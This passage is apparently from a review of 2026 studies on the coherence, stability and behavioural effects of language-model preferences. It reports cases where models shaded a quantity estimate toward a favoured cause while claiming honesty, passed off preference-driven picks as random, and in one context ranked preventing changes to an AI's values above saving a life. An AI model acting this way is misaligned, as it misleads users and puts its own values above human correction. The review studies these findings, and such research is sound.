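Unequal variances cannot produce a cycle among majorities, though, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When choosing whom the car should sacrifice, the model more often than not picked a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. This is only one of the 19,600 sets of three that 50 items make. The average excess doesn't show how common cycles are, because it combines them with cases where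 A still beats C, but less often than it should.

The labels on the options may also cause some of the violations. The published algorithm labels the two items in each pair with random letters and keeps those letters for all wordings and both orders. If a model favours certain letters, its answers to every question about a pair will lean the same way, and this will look like a preference that fits no ranking. Drawing new letters for each question would largely remove the problem.

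To test their explanation, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model in which each answer is either a coin toss or follows one of up to five rankings, drawn at random with fixed weights. The pooled choices can be intransitive even though every ranking is transitive. Suppose a third of answers follow the ranking A, B, C, another third follow B, C, A, and the rest follow C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785.

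If ranking $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, the effective number of rankings is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big).$$

This equals 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 2 when two rankings share it equally. On the Moral Machine items, it ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.89 figure may be less reliable because the method allows at most five rankings and was less accurate on simulated data that really had five.

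The mixture model predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. However, in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, strong stochastic transitivity failed even though the effective number of rankings was 1.00. Something other than a mixture of rankings must produce those violations, perhaps unequal noise or a bias toward certain letters. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which had one ranking on half-lives but an average excess of 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study.

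A model can also have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues sensibly call this confusion. They interpret the rankings in the moral task as competing values, but confusion about who the characters are or what the question means could produce the same pattern.

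### Moral choices, one prompt at a time

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found little support for mixtures. They took seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, and described a violation of each in a sentence. The model had to choose the morally worse of two situations, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans.

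Wasson and colleagues tested five models on six groups of violations, from more to less severe. They used two presentation orders for each group, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model, or 60 sets in total. For each comparison, they recorded the probability that the model gave to "1" or "2" as the first token, or unit of text, in its reply, rather than sampling repeated answers.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the majority choices. Random choices would fit one only 0.24% of the time, because just 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 comparisons are transitive. But only eight sets still fitted a ranking when every choice needed a probability of at least 90%. Six of those came from GPT-5.2, whose majority choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

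Some of these successes may be due to the order of the options. If the questions always put first the principle that comes earlier in a fixed list, a model that always chose Situation 1 would produce a perfectly consistent ranking identical to that list. In one group of violations, reversing the order of every pair nearly reversed the ranking of xAI's Grok. Across the study, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

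Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. This condition is strict in a way that's easy to miss. If a model always picks x over y and always picks y over z, every ranking in the mixture must put x above z, so x must always beat z too. More generally, any mixture must satisfy

$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1.$$

In this example, a model that picks x over z only 90% of the time has an obvious single ranking, but no mixture of rankings can reproduce its choices. Wasson and colleagues tested the full requirement by searching for weights on all 5,040 rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

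This makes the conflict with the mixture study less sharp. Wasson and colleagues examined one wording and one order at a time and required an almost exact match, whereas Chawla and colleagues pooled four wordings and two orders before fitting their mixture, then judged the mixture by whether it predicted choices better than a single ranking did. If a model follows different rankings under different wordings, pooling its answers necessarily produces a mixture.

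Averaging had a similar effect in the moral-values data. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. The mixture result isn't surprising, because averaging can create a fit to a mixture but never destroy one.

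Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders. This is reasonable if position affects every answer similarly, since the effects then roughly cancel. But their measures of fit describe the averaged choices, and a model's answers in a single order may be less coherent.

### Dollar values and irrelevant options

A model's rankings can be stable even when the numbers it attaches to them are not. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of someone's preferences and asked them to estimate how much flights, apartments and hotel rooms were worth to that person. Because this tests judgements made on someone else's behalf, it is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

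Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for room X and $250 for room Y. If X costs $280 and Y costs $200, she gains $20 from X and $50 from Y. In answer to a separate question, the model estimates how much Y's price would have to change to make her indifferent between the two offers. To be consistent, it should answer that the price would have to rise by $30.

Depending on the model, 41.7% to 87.5% of such comparisons showed a discrepancy that sampling error could not easily explain. No model had a single set of dollar values that fitted all its average answers. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. Although the amounts were often inconsistent with each other, the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons.

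The number of failed tests is a poor way to compare these models. Qwen 3.6 27B failed the fewest tests but had the largest errors on hotels, presumably because its answers varied so much that few discrepancies could be distinguished from noise. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 had smaller errors than the three open-weight models on apartments and hotels, but not consistently on flights. This is some evidence that stronger models are more coherent, though part of the difference may again be due to reliability.

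In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found a similar split between order and strength. They had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The choices were transitive or very nearly so, and the models reliably preferred clearly better investments. One of the two weakest results was on reflexivity, which requires a model to value an option equally wherever it appears in the list.

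The other tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that adding a third option should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. If a model picks A over B by four to one, the odds should still be four to one when C is available, even though the model will sometimes pick C. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a plainly inferior investment could shift these odds, but it rarely changed which of the original two the model preferred unless the model was close to indifferent.

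This is a particular problem for fitted utilities, because the distances between them come from how often a model picks each option. If position or an irrelevant third option changes those frequencies, the distances change too. One can then trust that a model ranks A above B without trusting an estimate of how much more it values A.

### Scale, reasoning or training

Some of these results favour larger or newer models. Gemma 4 31B had smaller excess violations of strong stochastic transitivity than the older Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks that Chawla and colleagues used, but the two models differ in data and training as well as size. In a similar comparison, Qwen 3.6 35B did better than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and city populations, but its excess on moral dilemmas was more than twice as large.

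The three GPT-5.4 models belong to the same generation, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Size predicted how accurately they recognised the better of two similar outcomes, but not whether their choices stayed consistent when the alternative was unrelated. Knowing that a mild recession is better than a severe one is close to ordinary knowledge, and larger models would be expected to have more of that.

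The evidence for reasoning comes from a cleaner experiment, because Ajayi and colleagues could switch it on and off in the same model. Reasoning raised the ladder score in five of six models, but by only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron 3 Super, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score by 9. The large gains were all in the GPT-5.4 models, whose output was limited to about a paragraph (150 tokens for Nano and Mini, 200 for Standard). Replies cut off before the final letter would have dropped out of the results, possibly leaving the easier choices. Wasson and colleagues required an immediate answer, as did Buchanan and Foster, so their findings may not hold for models that reason first.

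Post-training may matter more than size or reasoning. GLM-4.5 is the only model in these studies tested both before and after post-training. The base model passed on 10.1% of ladder curves, and the finished model, without reasoning, passed on 79.5%. Neither size nor reasoning made nearly as large a difference in the ladder study.

Some of that gap is probably an artifact, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its probabilities instead of its sampled answers. If they used those probabilities as win rates, exact ties would be rare and even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. A finished model's curve can pass even when several counts in a row are identical. The base model also showed a significant rising trend in 87.4% of curves, compared with 79.1% for the finished model. This shows that it was responding to improvements in the outcomes, so post-training may have made its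 choices more decisive without creating the underlying ranking.

DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 14B started as the same pretrained network, and DeepSeek distilled its version from a much larger reasoning model. That version had smaller excess violations than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes, city populations and half-lives, but about twice the excess on moral dilemmas (7.8 percentage points against 3.9). Size and pretraining can't explain these differences, though post-training or the reasoning it taught the model to do could. These changes didn't always make the model more coherent.

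Buchanan and Foster showed that further training can also instil a chosen preference. They trained an open-weight model towards several levels of risk tolerance, and its investment choices closely matched the targets. If post-training and reasoning account for much of the gain in coherence, the coherence of later models will depend partly on what developers choose to train for.

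## Whether preferences stay the same when the task changes

Most studies so far question the model outside of any task. But people mostly use language models for tasks such as drafting an article or fixing a program, and a far more capable successor would presumably also make its choices while working. If a model's preferences change with the task, we can learn little about those choices from a utility function measured with isolated questions.

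### Changing only the form of the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the survey would alter the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the survey into six other languages, including Arabic and Korean. They also changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. Finally, they placed the questions after long software logs about unrelated bugs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with one another.

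The utilities are therefore unlikely to be a product of English wording or of labelling an option "A". The checks are weaker evidence about the finer ordering, because the extremes dominate a correlation in a list that runs from a coffee mug to an asteroid strike. If we rank 50 outcomes and then swap neighbouring blocks of four, 48 of them move four places, yet the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.96 with the old one. The check with software logs also didn't test choices made during a task, because the model read about a bug and then answered an unrelated question, rather than choosing as part of the repair.

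### Always picking "A"

The order of the options does affect which one a model picks. When GPT-4o has no clear favourite, it tends to pick "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as indifference, partly because averaging the answers over both orders first makes utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

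In their example, GPT-4o has to choose between a car and $3,000, and it picks "A" in both orders. If the sum rises to $10,000, it takes the money in both orders, and if the sum falls to $1,000, it takes the car.

However, averaging would improve the fit even if the habit had nothing to do with indifference. The Thurstonian model has no term for position, so any bias towards one letter looks like noise until averaging the two orders cancels it out. The car example shows that GPT-4o has real preferences on either side of $3,000, but not that it is indifferent at $3,000. Raising the sum slightly would test this. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have either a gap in its preferences or a weak preference that its habit overrides.

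Averaging over both orders can hide a weak preference. Suppose a model would pick a kayak over a mug 73% of the time, or at odds of about 2.7 to 1, if the order of the options had no effect. If order does matter, and multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by 55, the model picks the kayak 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, so the fitted utilities correctly rank the kayak above the mug, but only slightly, and most of the strength of the preference is lost.

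A more direct test of indifference is to let the model say that it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in different countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o consistently valued them equally. Without the midpoint, it ranked the countries much as it had in the 2025 survey. If GPT-4o reliably chose the same letter when it was indifferent, averaging over both orders of the options should have removed that ranking from the survey. Perhaps GPT-4o has a slight preference that appears only when it can't answer "equal", or perhaps "equal" is just the answer that its post-training rewarded.

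*Mind the Gap* reports a similar effect in 24 models. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends", between 48% and 100% of each model's stated preferences were neutral. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", which suggests that its preferences may be conditional rather than missing.

### The same choice in an article, an essay or a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to five models in five deployment contexts. A deployment context is the task a model is carrying out when it makes a choice. In the neutral context, the models saw only the question. In the other four, they had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). For these four, the researchers added a line before the question naming the task and a line after it telling the model to reason within that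 task before choosing. The models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

The first experiment was about 15 countries. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which of two countries had better vibes or cooler people, and two were factual (which was more democratic and which had the higher life expectancy). For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, making 300 comparisons. The model's choices differed significantly in 37% of them, whereas chance would produce about 5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested paraphrasing and temperature changes as controls. Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons and temperature changes in 5%, compared with 37% for context.

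These tests used only answers that stayed the same when the options swapped places, and the share of such answers also varied with context. By the study's counts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in both orders about 92% of the time in the neutral context, but only 72% of the time within a Reddit post. All five models were most consistent in the neutral context. Researchers usually measure coherence with bare questions, so their results may overstate how coherent a model is when it is working on a task.

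The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in the 2025 survey, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and a nuclear war. The broad ordering hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. World events moved least, while animals and human lives moved more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a particular world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

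Exchange rates, the amount of one good that a model's utilities treat as equal to one unit of another, were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Rates in any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some of this variation is sampling noise, because five estimates of the same rate would also differ. Repeating a single context five times would show how much. Trhlik and colleagues also measured utilities relative to "no change", which they set at zero, and ratios become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero. That may explain some of the most extreme cases, where the rate changed more than twentyfold.

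### Why five models don't make a trend

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest number of significant shifts in the country experiment (33 of 60), and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest (15 of 60). Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context increases with capability. If so, the more capable a model is, the less a survey in one context would reveal about its choices in others.

| Model | Significant shifts on taste, of 40 | Significant shifts on facts, of 20 | Average places an outcome moved, of 50 | Outcome comparisons with a significant change of rank | Median shift in exchange rate |
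|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 5 | 2.7 | 12.0% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 5 | 1.5 | 17.4% | 2.15× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 | 6 | 2.9 | 17.6% | 2.49× |
| Qwen3 30B | 20 | 1 | 3.0 | 29.4% | 2.33× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 14 | 2.6 | 33.0% | 3.68× |

Five models are too few to establish that sensitivity to a change of task increases with capability. They come from four developers and differ in data, architecture and post-training as well as in capability. Even if capability had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the strongest of the five was the most sensitive and the weakest was the least sensitive.

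The measures also give conflicting results. Claude's lead in the country experiment comes entirely from the factual questions, since Qwen3 30B shifted slightly more often on matters of taste. In the second experiment, outcomes moved about as far in Llama 3.1 8B's rankings as in Claude's, but far fewer of the moves were significant. This is probably because the smaller model's answers are noisier. Noise makes rankings drift between any two runs and makes real shifts harder to detect, so neither column measures sensitivity alone.

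The two Llama models are the closest thing here to a comparison of sizes. The larger one had more significant shifts, but its outcomes moved only about half as far. A better test would use many sizes from one family and repeat each context several times to measure the noise.

### Unstable values, or stable values applied to different occasions

These results may mean that models have no settled values, only tendencies that each kind of text brings out. Reddit users, journalists and pupils value different things, and models learn from all of them. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that in each context, a model draws on values it picked up from that kind of writing.

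The model may instead have stable values and adapt its choices to the task. A speechwriter makes different choices for a wedding and a funeral without changing her values. In a vlog script, the model has to speak as the user, so its choice of the coolest country may be a guess about the user's taste. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish changed preferences from changed guesses about what the user expects.

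Some evidence suggests that models' values are stable. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 moral dilemmas that escalated over five steps, and showed each model its own earlier choices at every step. They scored how often a model chose each value when it was an option, from −0.5 for strong avoidance to 0.5 for strong preference. The models mostly kept favouring the same values, but the strength of those preferences changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness, for example, rose from 0.026 to 0.182. All nine models consistently favoured care, though a few scores for sanctity changed sign. One would expect this pattern if the models had stable values and faced harder cases. But each step also posed a new question, so the changes in strength may just reflect the content of the later dilemmas.

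Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, found less stability when they varied the number of options. They wrote six possible actions for each of 1,079 dilemmas, one for each of six moral values. GPT-4o often endorsed the action based on sanctity when it was the only option, but rarely chose it from a longer list. These answers are consistent, since a model can approve of one action and still prefer another. Llama 3 70B often chose the action based on authority from a list, but rejected it when it was the only option. These answers are harder to reconcile, unless the model disapproved of the other actions even more.

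Good judgement doesn't seem to explain all of the context-sensitivity, and the factual questions are the clearest evidence of this. Life expectancy is the same in a vlog as in a news article, yet Claude's answers about it differed significantly in six of ten comparisons between contexts. Claude also ranked being in debt more favourably when writing a Reddit post, which is hard to justify unless it was joking. At least some of the sensitivity therefore has little to do with values. But the broad ordering of preferences was stable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have no settled values.

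To distinguish the two readings, researchers have to decide in advance which differences between contexts a sensible chooser could care about. Otherwise any pattern of choices can count as consistent, because one could always treat saving a life while writing an essay and saving a life while writing a news article as different outcomes.

A better experiment would keep the consequences the same in every context. Researchers could tell a model that a charity will fund whichever project it picks and that no reader will ever see the choice, then ask it to choose in the middle of an article, an essay and a vlog. If the model has stable values, it should pick the same project each time. Researchers could also ask the model separately what the user would prefer. If those guesses changed with the context but the model's choice didn't, guesses about the user would be a good explanation of the original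 shifts.

### Whose preferences a survey measures

Asking whether a model's preferences are stable assumes that the model is the one that has them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the preferences we see belong mainly to a character. A network learns to simulate many kinds of people in pretraining, and post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, the one users mostly interact with. On this view, a preference belongs to the Assistant much as ambition belongs to Macbeth rather than to Shakespeare.

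Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network might have alien aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it might have no aims and run characters the way a computer runs programs.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which the user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to decide between them. Heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model it was built from showed no such bias, so the bias must have come from post-training.

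In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they fitted utilities to the model's choices and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict those utilities. They then went further and altered the activations along the probe's direction. When they raised one task's predicted utility and lowered the other's, the chance that the model chose the task with the raised utility went from about 1% to 99%.

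Gilg and colleagues also prompted the model to play other characters, one of them evil. The evil character's utilities had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). Yet the probe trained on the Assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which is modest but shows that the probe was tracking more than the Assistant's own preferences. The network seems to represent things as good in partly the same way for different characters, while the character determines which things it represents that way. The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying set of preferences common to all the characters.

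This may not hold in larger models. In Qwen 3.5 122B, altering the activations had no comparable effect, and the probe did not transfer between the Assistant and a sadistic character instilled through further training. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent different characters more separately.

How to interpret the 2025 survey also depends on what counts as one chooser. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider which entity would be the mind, if language models have minds at all. Their candidates include, roughly, the process behind a single conversation, a character within one conversation, and a character that a model sustains across many. The survey sampled its answers independently. If each conversation is a separate chooser, the survey found agreement among a large population of choosers. If the character persists across conversations, the survey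 questioned one chooser many times.

If preferences belong to the character, a developer could preserve them by pretraining a new network and giving it the old character, or change them by training a different character into the old network. It would therefore be a mistake to treat successive models as a single agent growing up. How well today's preferences predict those of later models depends largely on which character developers choose to train.

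However, developers don't fully control this. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots enters the training data for later ones and appears to influence their characters. A new model could therefore pick up traits from what people have written about its predecessors, and presumably about other companies' models too.

On the character view, coherence may also rise because more capable networks are better at staying in character. If so, they would portray a cruel character more consistently too. Marks and colleagues think much more post-training could eventually produce aims that belong to no character, though they saw no clear sign of this in 2025. If that happened, a survey of the Assistant's preferences could miss the most important aims.

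## Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A person's preferences can be perfectly consistent without affecting what they do. Someone could have complete and transitive preferences about the beauty of the world's flags, give the same ranking every year, and never act on it. So the third step of the inference, that measured preferences guide what models do, needs separate evidence.

In addition to forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions and counted how often a model named the option with the highest fitted utility. This share grew with scale, reaching over 60% of questions for the largest models. The ranking is therefore not just a product of the forced-choice format. But the models were still only stating choices, and nothing happened as a result.

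### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work when the reward is an outcome they rank highly. They tested seven models with four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving different numbers of lives, grouped by religion, animal species or country (for example, 60 giant pandas saved from dying), and the fourth consisted of political policies. They used the 2025 study's method to fit utilities to forced choices for each model and kind of outcome. The table shows the held-out accuracy of the fits.

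| Model | Religions | Animals | Countries | Policies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.6% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.3% | 95.9% | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.7% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 88.9% | 93.6% |
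| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.3% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| All seven | 98.6% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 94.4% |

The fits are very good, though many of the pairs are again easy. A model that prefers saving 1,000 people to saving one will get most of the religion questions "right" whatever it thinks of the religions. The fits are worst for policies, which have no numbers to compare. Qwen3.5 9B, with about nine billion parameters, is only two points behind Qwen3.6 Plus, so there is little sign of a size effect.

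The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems of technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison, a model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

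Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

This result would mean little if the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, or if the models always wrote equally well. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges. The first compared prompts with and without a plea to make the greatest possible effort, with funding for a children's hospital as the reward in both. The second called the model "world-class" in one prompt and "skilled" in the other. The third compared a harmful cause with no cause, after removing outright refusals.

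| Text whose wins are counted | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

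The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect the difference.

### How far to trust the null result

The judges declared a tie in more than half of the main comparisons, leaving only 3,865 decided pairs. The ties make small effects harder to detect, but they also limit how large the effect could be. Even if the true win rate were at the top of the interval, 53.6%, the preferred outcome would produce the better text in only about three more pairs per hundred, ties included, than the dispreferred one.

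Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes were too similar in utility to make a difference. Pairs with larger utility gaps did not reliably favour the preferred side, although the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Letting the models reason before writing their essays had no effect either. A preferred outcome also didn't help on coding problems, where tests decide whether an answer is correct. The models solved 57.7% of them for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive.

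A more serious doubt is whether a model would believe the promised reward. A human writer told that a sponsor would cure 1,000 people of a terminal illness if her essay won would probably assume she was in a psychology experiment. She might care a great deal about the 1,000 people and still write her usual essay. The results for harmful causes are some evidence against this explanation, because those promises were equally implausible and the writing still got worse. But a model trained to hold back whenever objectionable text appears could write worse without believing that anything depends on its work.

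It's also unclear whether writing quality is the right thing to measure. The plea for effort is an instruction, which a model can follow without having any preferences. For the reward to work, the model has to prefer the outcome, recognise that better writing makes it more likely, and write better for that reason. A model that has the preference might still fail at the second or third step. Developers also train models to be helpful regardless of who benefits, much as we expect a nurse to take equal care of patients whether or not she likes them. Such a model might still act on its preferences when deciding what to do, even if they never affect the quality of its work.

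The effect of harmful causes suggests that some values do influence behaviour, and this can be reconciled with the main result. In three of the four kinds of outcome, even the lowest-ranked options are mildly good, such as saving one cockroach. The main comparison is therefore mostly between a large benefit and a small one, while the comparison involving harmful causes is between a harm and nothing. Because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, the fitted numbers don't show where benefits end and harms begin. Someone who prints posters might take the same care over those for a cat show and a cancer charity, but do a sloppy job for a hate group. Her values would affect her work, but how she ranked the cat show and the charity wouldn't predict how much care she took over each.

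The policy results count somewhat against this reading. The low-ranked policies included a national abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty, which the models may well have classed as harmful, yet larger utility gaps didn't reliably raise the preferred side's win rate there either. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. So the last comparison is evidence that deliberately trained aversions affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the unintended preferences that make the 2025 survey worrying, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

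### Advice, refusals and biased answers

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied several kinds of behaviour in the same five unnamed frontier models. They first measured how the models ranked 72 entities to which a user might donate. Rankings from pairwise choices closely matched rankings the models gave directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then tested the models' behaviour in separate conversations, so that a model could not simply stay consistent with an answer it had just given.

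All five models recommended donations to the entities they preferred. The correlation between preference and advice was 0.94 to 0.98 for choices between two entities, and 0.80 to 0.91 when the models divided an imaginary $100,000. This matters to users, who could follow the advice. But it is weak evidence about motivation, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and one opinion about which entity is worthier would answer both.

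The refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when it concerned entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But safety training could make a model both rank a controversial entity low and refuse to give advice about it, without either causing the other.

The results for task performance were mixed. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after reading that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. The effects were tiny. In one of the first two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity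 challenges, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect in any model, but they had too few trials to rule out a small one. They also kept reasoning to a minimum, so the study tests immediate responses more than deliberate pursuit of a goal.

Larger effects may appear when a task leaves the model free to choose among plausible answers. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause to some degree. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then kept lowering its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while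 repeatedly claiming that its estimate was honest.

This is evidence against the idea that models ignore consequences they read about in a prompt. The result may differ from the essay competition's because the answer controls the outcome more directly. A model can decide the bet by giving a different number of giraffe spots, whereas writing a better essay only improves the odds against unknown rivals. The bet also sets a good cause against a bad one, so it resembles the harmful-cause comparison more than the main one.

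Another experiment by Betley and colleagues links stated preferences to behaviour more closely. They first asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, while mostly presenting the choice as random. Preferences stated in one setting therefore influenced choices in another, despite the user's request for a random pick.

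In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's finding on effort. It would be premature to reject a finding based on 8,400 comparisons because of one exploratory result, but that result suggests that an essay competition doesn't represent all work. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small and that they didn't test high-stakes real-world tasks.

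### Games and medical decisions

Researchers can infer preferences from a series of decisions in games or diagnoses and compare them with what models express elsewhere. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with other goals. In the common-pool resource game, each player gains by taking more from a shared stock, but the stock declines if everyone does. The researchers described a player's utility in terms of its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes, and also estimated these preferences from 15 standard tests taken outside the games.

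The preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict how the language models played the games. However, a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. So the choices in the games had something in common that the tests did not measure, perhaps because the tests mostly examine one motive at a time.

The element shared between games could be limited planning or a tendency to repeat the previous move, both of which are in the fitted model, rather than a set of values. Abels and colleagues had good reason to include them, since a player who takes too much from the stock may be greedy or may not have thought about the next round. They also assigned the language models 24 personas, such as players who care about the environment. This is useful for testing whether models follow instructions about values, but it makes the results less direct evidence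 of a model's default preferences.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied simplified medical diagnoses. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Together, these answers show how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. If we leave out deferral, a decision-maker who minimises expected cost should diagnose the condition whenever

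$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of illness, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. Suppose a model claims that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose at any probability above 10%. If it actually starts diagnosing at 25%, its decisions treat a missed illness as only three times as bad.

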